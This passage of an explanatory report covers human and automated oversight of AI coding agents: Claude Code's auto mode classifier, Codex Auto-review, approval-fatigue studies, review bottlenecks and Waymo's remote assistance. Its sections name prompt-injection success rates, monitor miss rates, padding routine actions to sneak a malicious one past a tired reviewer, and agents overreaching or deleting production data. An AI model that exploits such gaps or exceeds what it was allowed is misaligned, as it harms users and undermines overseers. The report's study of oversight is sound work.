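Nobody is there to handle an escalation during an unattended run, so in March Claude Code ended any such run that reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now still blocks the action but lets the agent continue with the rest of the job. That avoids losing a night's work to a false alarm, but it also removes a point at which a struggling agent would have stopped. A firm that wants tighter restrictions can use another mode, in which Claude Code allows an unattended agent only read-only and pre-approved actions and denies any that would need a prompt.

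Anthropic has moved the decision on one kind of action back from the classifier to a person. In September, the classifier ruled on commands to delete a critical location, such as the user's entire home directory. Now, when Claude Code recognises such a command in a terminal session, by default it asks the user and starts a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, it denies the deletion and the agent continues with other work. AWS recommends this kind of safe default for when a reviewer does not respond.

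### Production systems and the current defaults

Anthropic advises people to review the most serious changes themselves. In its March post, it warned that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and it repeated the advice for production systems in August, when it announced the new default. Some customers already do this. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. Kai Zhou at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent comments on other people's code.

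This advice depends on the user recognising a high-stakes change and remembering to switch modes. An ask rule is more reliable, as it makes Claude Code request approval for a particular command even in auto mode. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of pushing code, but warns that the rule matches the command as written. A firm should therefore test that the rule covers the forms of the command its agents use. The classifier also blocks a production release by default unless the user specifically asks for it.

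The default matters because many users never change it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the setting in March as a research preview that users had to turn on, and still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* for the technology site 9to5Mac. Since version 2.1.283 it has been the default on every plan and provider for interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

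Unattended runs still start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, so Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or program grants it. Sessions also start in manual mode at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health records. Users who had already chosen another mode can keep it, and administrators can switch auto mode off.

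### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. The main difference is that review begins only when Codex asks to act outside the sandbox. A second agent then decides in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox and sent 720 to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

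The reviewer also works from different evidence. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer reads the messages the agent has shown the user and the agent's tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. It may therefore be able to tell where a job number came from, which Anthropic's classifier often can't, but it is also exposed to the agent's arguments and to planted text. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same overreaching actions. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. If routine actions trigger too many reviews, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox first, so that the reviewer does not become used to approving them.

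The published miss rates are not comparable because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real sessions. Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreaching actions in OpenAI's test, and the miss rate in Anthropic's test was 17%. OpenAI says that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison, limited to prompt injection, from the testing firm Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The result is little evidence of how the two reviewers compare, because most of the gap existed without them. With all permission checks off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review prevented about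 two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, whereas auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

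## What people catch when they approve every action

Auto mode and Auto-review both make decisions that developers used to make. How much protection a team loses by handing over these decisions depends on how many dangerous actions its developers were catching. When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in August 2026, it reported that people who had to approve every action refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

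### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for coding research. They worked in an environment set up for the study and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

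Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtracting these figures shows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

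| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an objection from either the classifier or the tester had been enough to stop a command, they would have caught 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If the testers' misses were independent of the classifier's, the testers should have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they refused 6. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

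In practice the gain could be smaller still because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. A developer who knows that a classifier has already passed a command may read it less carefully than these testers did. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier in auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands, which were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

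Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who met it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop reflects a difference that existed from the first prompt.

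### How far the 13.6% carries

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it supports a product change in the same announcement. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment.

The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs. A developer whose own customer database is at stake has more reason to read a command and is more likely to recognise the name of a production server. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than a developer with a deadline. The first effect is probably larger, in which case 13.6% is too low for people working on their own systems, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

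More seriously, Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, their 17% catch rate early in a session would be well above that, but their 5% rate late in a session would be barely above it, so a late refusal would be almost no evidence that the command was dangerous.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

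Users now approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Neither figure proves that people have stopped reading the prompts, because if one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all prompts.

Anthropic compares prompts with plans, the outlines that Claude Code can present for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans. This shows that many people read what the agent proposes when the decision is large enough to interest them. But a developer may reject a plan only because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous proposals.

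Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. For each session, a model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

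These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often sessions go wrong overall. Anthropic gives no session counts, so the sampling error is unknown. Users also chose their own mode at the time. People who chose auto mode may have worked on different projects or given clearer instructions, and the safety systems may have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons. The difference is consistent with the experiment, but it is weaker supporting evidence than it first appears.

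### An experiment with a higher detection rate

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. The user's requests called for 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond the requests, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

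The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions but only 5.9% of the required ones, so they were clearly distinguishing between the two.

Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the higher rate. More than a third of the requests were overreaching, and nobody had to answer more than 18. Each request described the action in everyday words and named the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants had also just answered questions about similar actions, which may have alerted them. Overreach is not always dangerous, and 30 of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The group blocked about 68% of the other overreaching requests. People can evidently review well under some conditions, but the experiment wasn't designed to show which matter most.

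Developers' own accounts are closer to Anthropic's result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 users of coding agents, found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high among careful code reviewers, at 61%. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, against 43% among those who knew of none. That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because frequent users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Warning developers about the risk does not seem to be enough to make them read the prompts.

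### Reviewers over seven months

Fatigue within a session might wear off overnight. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a more gradual change across many reviews. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes from AI agents in public projects, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

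Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. They found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate, and some reviewers may have learned to give the agents more suitable tasks.

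### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each request tires the reviewer, sending her more of them can reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this into a simple model. An automated guard gives every action a risk score, lets the low scores run and escalates the rest to a person. The chance that this person judges a dangerous action correctly is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

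where n is the number of requests she has had to review and C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes up to the 25th request. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays. The number of dangerous actions that get through is

dangerous actions let through = those the guard never escalates + the sum of 1 − r(n) over those it does

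Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day and 10 of them are dangerous. The table shows three settings for the guard, assuming the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue.

| Actions escalated | Dangerous ones among them | Missed by the guard | Missed by the reviewer | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 40 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

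Escalating 40 of the 100 actions is safest here. If the guard escalates only 25, it lets too many dangerous actions run, and if it escalates all 100, the reviewer is exhausted for the second half of the queue.

This result also depends on the guard being able to pick out the risky actions. If it chose 40 at random, only 4 of the 10 dangerous actions would reach the reviewer, and about 6.2 would get through, more than under full escalation. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five of the dangerous actions she sees, so if the guard cannot rank actions at all, sending her everything is always better. A firm should therefore test its guard before cutting the number of requests.

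Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, two thirds of which he had labelled dangerous. The risk scores came from running fixed rules and a language model, but the reviewer was simulated. With the reviewer's capacity set to 25, the best setting escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating every action let 57% through. Turan says that escalating only some actions works best in the model because of the assumed fatigue curve, and that only a study of real reviewers could confirm the result.

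The same simulation shows how an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind routine ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, adding 50 routine actions is enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard escalates 26%, the reviewer still catches the malicious action until the attacker has added about 100 routine ones.

The curve's most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. Suppose the reviewer in the example catches 17% in her first fifty requests and 5% after that. She then catches 1.1 of the 10 dangerous actions if the guard sends her all 100 requests, and 1.5 if it sends the riskiest 40. She misses most dangerous actions even when fresh, so reducing her load helps only a little.

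### When oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this problem grows with use. To judge an agent's action, people need attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and knowledge of the work. During a session, they must do their own task while following plans, commands and results that arrive faster than they can read. Over a longer period, they do less of the work themselves and lose the skill to recognise mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, since the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

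The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, in which developers may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it in training. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour them, and later reviewers will find it harder to notice what is missing.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task. Much of the paper's evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from developers' own reports. This evidence makes a loss of skill plausible but doesn't measure it in people who approve agents' actions, and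 the feedback loop is a hypothesis. If the paper is right about skills, rest will not be enough, because it doesn't restore knowledge that someone has stopped using.

### Fewer and larger decisions

One remedy is to ask people to review a plan or a batch of changes instead of every command. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. This suits unreleased edits, but it comes too late to stop a database deletion.

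The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. But a plan can leave out the dangerous step. A plan for the PocketOS agent's routine task, for example, would probably not have mentioned a deletion. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Large batches are also harder to check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes to several files.

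*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm steps during a task rather than give one confirmation at the end. This preference doesn't show whether people catch more errors when they confirm steps along the way.

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions in Yan's experiment. One group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they saw. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but the experiment did not test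 this. Yan also recruited some of that group separately after the initial random assignment. A session of 18 actions caused little fatigue for the rules to relieve, so the result is weaker evidence about a developer who faces hundreds of prompts.

### Evidence shown with the request

A reviewer can only judge what the request shows her. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of the code before and after a change) were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review. These included reading secrets and running destructive commands. Diffs may help because they give people something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely. A survey can't separate these explanations. Yan's experiment doesn't measure the effect of plain descriptions either, because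 all participants saw the same ones.

Deciding what kind of evidence to show is harder. AWS recommends including the agent's reasoning in each request, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can anchor reviewers, who then start from the agent's conclusion and look for reasons to agree. A request that repeated the PocketOS agent's guess about staging would have encouraged approval. It would have been safer for the software around the agent to look up and show that the volume held production data, deletion was immediate, and the latest usable backup was three months old. This would also have made reversibility clearer, as Salerno and colleagues recommend for permission systems after interviewing 18 practitioners and surveying 115.

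### Load limits for each reviewer

The evidence for limiting how many requests one person reviews is the drop in catch rate from 17% to 5% and Turan's simulation, but neither tested a limit. If fatigue caused the whole drop, a limit of fifty prompts would keep the catch rate nearer 17%, and reviewers would still miss about five in six dangerous commands. A limit would help more where fresh reviewers do well, as they apparently did in Yan's experiment.

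Mitchell and colleagues also propose compulsory breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, and Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long runs of approvals by one reviewer. Neither group tested its proposals. A firm that limits how many requests a reviewer handles also needs a second reviewer or a safe default for the requests above the limit.

Some tools reduce the number of prompts by letting users turn an approval into a standing rule. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" after forty prompts may only want the prompts to stop, but the rule will still apply the next morning, when she is rested.

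### Planted errors

A firm can measure its own reviewers by planting known errors among ordinary requests, as Anthropic did with its testers. Like Anthropic, it should change only what the reviewer sees, so that approving a planted request has no effect. It should also count how often reviewers refuse requests known to be harmless, which gives the false-alarm rate missing from Anthropic's study.

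*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors of two points on the rating scale and 55% of errors of four points, so the overall rate depends heavily on which errors are planted. The experts often noticed an error without changing their own rating. They revised their ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error, only slightly more often than the 17% for correct ratings.

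The online shop's refund review breaks even at a catch rate of 40%, so reviewers who caught 44% would barely clear it. Reviewers who caught 13.6% would save $1.36 per refund, which is less than each check costs. To measure a rate near 40% to within ten percentage points, the shop would need about 100 planted refunds. A whole team could review that many in a few weeks, but a single reviewer who sees one a week would need about two years.

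These tests measure how well people detect errors. Neither Anthropic nor *EduPanel* tested whether planting errors makes reviewers more careful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed error to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the scores in performance reviews. Reviewers who expect this might protect their scores by refusing more requests, which would raise both the detection rate and the number of false alarms.

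## A firm of 802 developers: when review becomes the limit

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose reviewers could not keep up after its developers doubled their output with AI.

### The mandate to double output

The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set them the goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer each month. Developers mainly used Cursor and Claude Code, and the company did not cap their spending on these tools.

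He and colleagues analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

AI use may not account for the whole rise. The most productive developers tended to adopt the tools early, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have overstated the tools' effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using other developers' output in the same month to remove changes that affected everyone. The comparison included 113 developers with no recorded use of either tool. Their main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026, with most of the gain building up gradually. Two other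 methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect, neither clearly different from zero.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers can't have met the target mainly by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer code isn't necessarily more useful, though.

The results are an upper envelope, according to He and colleagues, because conditions were unusually favourable. The company was young and keen on AI, and much of its code was new. Adoption raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Most firms can therefore expect a smaller rise in output. That would not necessarily make review easier, because a firm with few spare reviewers could fall behind after a much smaller rise.

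### Where the extra changes went

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. That left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The next table converts these shares into counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the mandate. The figures are approximate.

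| Human review | Before, out of 100 | Later, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments grew by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three a month throughout. Most of the additional changes were either approved without comments or not reviewed by any person. An approval without comments may follow a careful reading or none at all. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

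Human review also became slower. After the mandate, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Before volume surged, 90% of merged changes that received a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all merged changes, the equivalent time peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed careful human review. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

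Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub, human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, although maintainers may have read some without recording it.

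### What a flat revert rate can show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Either way, it is weak evidence about quality, because the company had changed the review that a pull request must pass before merging.

The revert rate is more informative. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If lighter review had let through many changes that quickly broke the product, developers would probably have reverted more of them, so the result is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Developers also didn't make a disproportionate number of bug fixes in the two weeks after their AI-written changes.

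But developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, and they often fix the fault with a new change instead. Undiscovered security holes don't raise the revert rate, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones.

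Total harm can also rise while the revert rate stays flat. If a company reverts 1% of its changes, it has 10 reverts in 1,000 changes and 31 in 3,100. Reverts come later than the changes they undo, so rapid growth in new changes lowers the rate for a while even if quality stays the same.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose a team can review 10 changes an hour. The simplest queueing model has one server, random arrivals and review times that vary at random. The average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is then:

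average hours = 1 / (10 − arrivals per hour)

At 8 arrivals an hour, a change takes half an hour on average. At 9.5 it takes two hours, so 19% more work makes the average time four times as long. The team still has enough capacity to review everything, but it has little spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

If AI doubles arrivals from 8 to 16 changes an hour, the formula no longer applies because the queue never settles. The backlog grows by six an hour and reaches 48 by the end of an eight-hour day, which is almost five hours of extra work for the team.

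No company can run like this for long. The table compares five possible responses, each at 16 arrivals an hour, with what happened at the 802-developer firm.

| Response | Effect in the example | At the company |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agents | A limit of 8 changes an hour restores the half-hour average | The target pushed output up |
| Add reviewers | With 50% more capacity, the backlog still grows by one an hour | 1.5 times as many reviewers |
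| Review less | Letting half the changes skip review restores the half-hour average | Human review fell from 89% to 68% of changes |
| Make changes easier to check | The team must review 18 an hour to restore the half-hour average | The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines |
| Let another model review first | The queue shrinks only if this saves people work | AI review rose from 19% to 84% of changes |

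The company's additional reviewers did not keep up with the review volume, so it coped mainly by reducing human review and using more AI review. Because both changed over the same period, it is hard to tell how either affected quality. He et al. did not measure how many bugs the AI reviewers caught.

Having a model review first doesn't shorten the queue if a person must still read every change and the model's comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-generated reviews neither saved expert developers time nor helped them find more serious bugs. The queue gets shorter when the model can settle some cases alone, but its accuracy then matters much more.

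### Does review hold back releases?

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matches each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised commits, the small saved changes that make up a pull request, by 180%. Releases, the packaged versions of software that users can install, rose by only 30%.

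| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, much of it human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for this effort. If output from one stage grows by a factor A and effort at the next stage stays fixed, output there grows by:

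(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage's output depends on the previous stage's. With θ at 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, 2.8 times as much input produces only 1.24 times as much output. Even unlimited input would produce no more than 1.26 times as much.

Review could be one cause of the gap, since it comes between opening a pull request and a release. But the model's "effort" also includes coordination and design decisions, and the estimates don't separate these from review. At He and colleagues' company, merged pull requests per engineer rose to 2.31 times their earlier level despite the pressure on reviewers, so review did not limit the increase in merged pull requests to anything near 30% there. The company achieved this partly by giving many changes less human review.

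Releases are also an imperfect measure of output. A team that releases monthly can double the changes in each version without releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no rise in total use of new apps during their first three months. Faster code review would not fix that if the apps are poor or customers haven't found them. Review is probably one of several bottlenecks, and these data can't show how much it contributes.

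### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before merging, and people found the rest only afterwards. The AI reviewers were not told that the changes contained bugs.

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments and cost $2.97 per change. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that had escaped review. The 64.2% is the study's strongest argument for AI review, because those bugs had already reached the shared code.

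Yang and colleagues also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and people and the AI together catch 82.1%. The human score is 50% by design, because half the sample consists of bugs that people caught. The combined score is the average of 100% for that half and 64.2% for the other. The test therefore doesn't measure how often human reviewers find bugs in general.

The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private repositories at one company, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. The reviewers also did worse on large changes and on changes meant to fix bugs. Both findings matter for He and colleagues' company, where pull requests were getting larger and bug fixes were increasing faster than other work.

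At $2.97 a review and a detection rate of 71.9%, AI review meets the break-even rule for checks when the expected loss from bugs exceeds about $4.13 per change. If 5% of changes contain a bug, it pays for itself once the average bug costs more than about $83. This calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms, which Yang and colleagues did not measure. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often judge correct code to be faulty. A firm could estimate its own costs by measuring, as *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) does, both the share of known defects a reviewer finds and the share of its comments that developers can act on.

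### Shared blind spots

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models correct their own and each other's mistakes on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, then the same model or a different one inspected it without running it and returned a final version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
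|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes on a second reading. Claude's ten failures were harder to fix. GPT-5.5 repaired no more of them than Claude did, and it also broke 13 correct solutions. In this test, choosing a capable reviewer mattered more than choosing a different model. However, contest problems are short and self-contained, and a reviewer that only comments would do less damage than one that rewrites the code.

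*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found more benefit from mixing models. The experiment used 30 pieces of AI-written code and text with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had apparently written the pieces caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. The result needs to be replicated, because Song had to exclude some records of doubtful origin and the paper is a single-author preprint.

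Even models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Song cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the figure may not apply to code review.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that people should still review large changes and those that depend on knowledge of the wider project. Human reviewers were also better than AI reviewers at finding maintainability problems, which a revert rate is unlikely to reveal.

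## Waymo's remote assistance: escalation when many cases arrive at once

Waymo's driverless taxis also send doubtful cases to a limited pool of people. Unlike a code change, which can sit in a review queue without harming anyone, a taxi may have to wait for its answer at a junction. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many taxis requested help at once that answers came late and cars blocked the streets. About three weeks later, a remote worker gave a taxi in Austin a wrong answer, and it drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

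### How a car asks for help

Waymo's driving software sends a request to a remote worker when it encounters an ambiguous situation, such as traffic cones that might close either of two lanes. Waymo said in a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey that the software may send one even when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available worker who has passed a test for that kind of question. Workers don't watch particular cars, and they return to a common pool after answering.

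According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the worker sees a 3D picture of what the software has detected and live video from the car's outside cameras, which the worker can rewind. Most exchanges are questions and answers, for instance about which lane the cones close. The worker can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

The software steers and brakes throughout, and it can reject a remote worker's advice. Waymo chose this design mainly because the scene can change while a worker is answering, and the car has the most recent view. In one of the company's examples, a worker suggested a path and the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter that path. The car also has to avoid collisions without waiting for a worker. An answer takes seconds on average, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before the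 worker replies. Tesla, by contrast, told Markey that its remote workers can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A more experienced team, based only in the United States, deals with collisions and the police.

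The ratio is a poor measure of workload without the number of requests per car, which Waymo withheld as a trade secret. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey only that requests per mile had fallen. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, states that none of the seven companies he asked disclosed how often their vehicles need help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes the car sent a worker a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for a reply.

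Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline of the power outage. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and by Waymo's account its cars coped well for several hours. At about 3 pm it began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

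The city's account of the afternoon differs from Waymo's. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March that trouble with the taxis began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Hourly request counts might settle the disagreement, but Waymo's filing doesn't include them.

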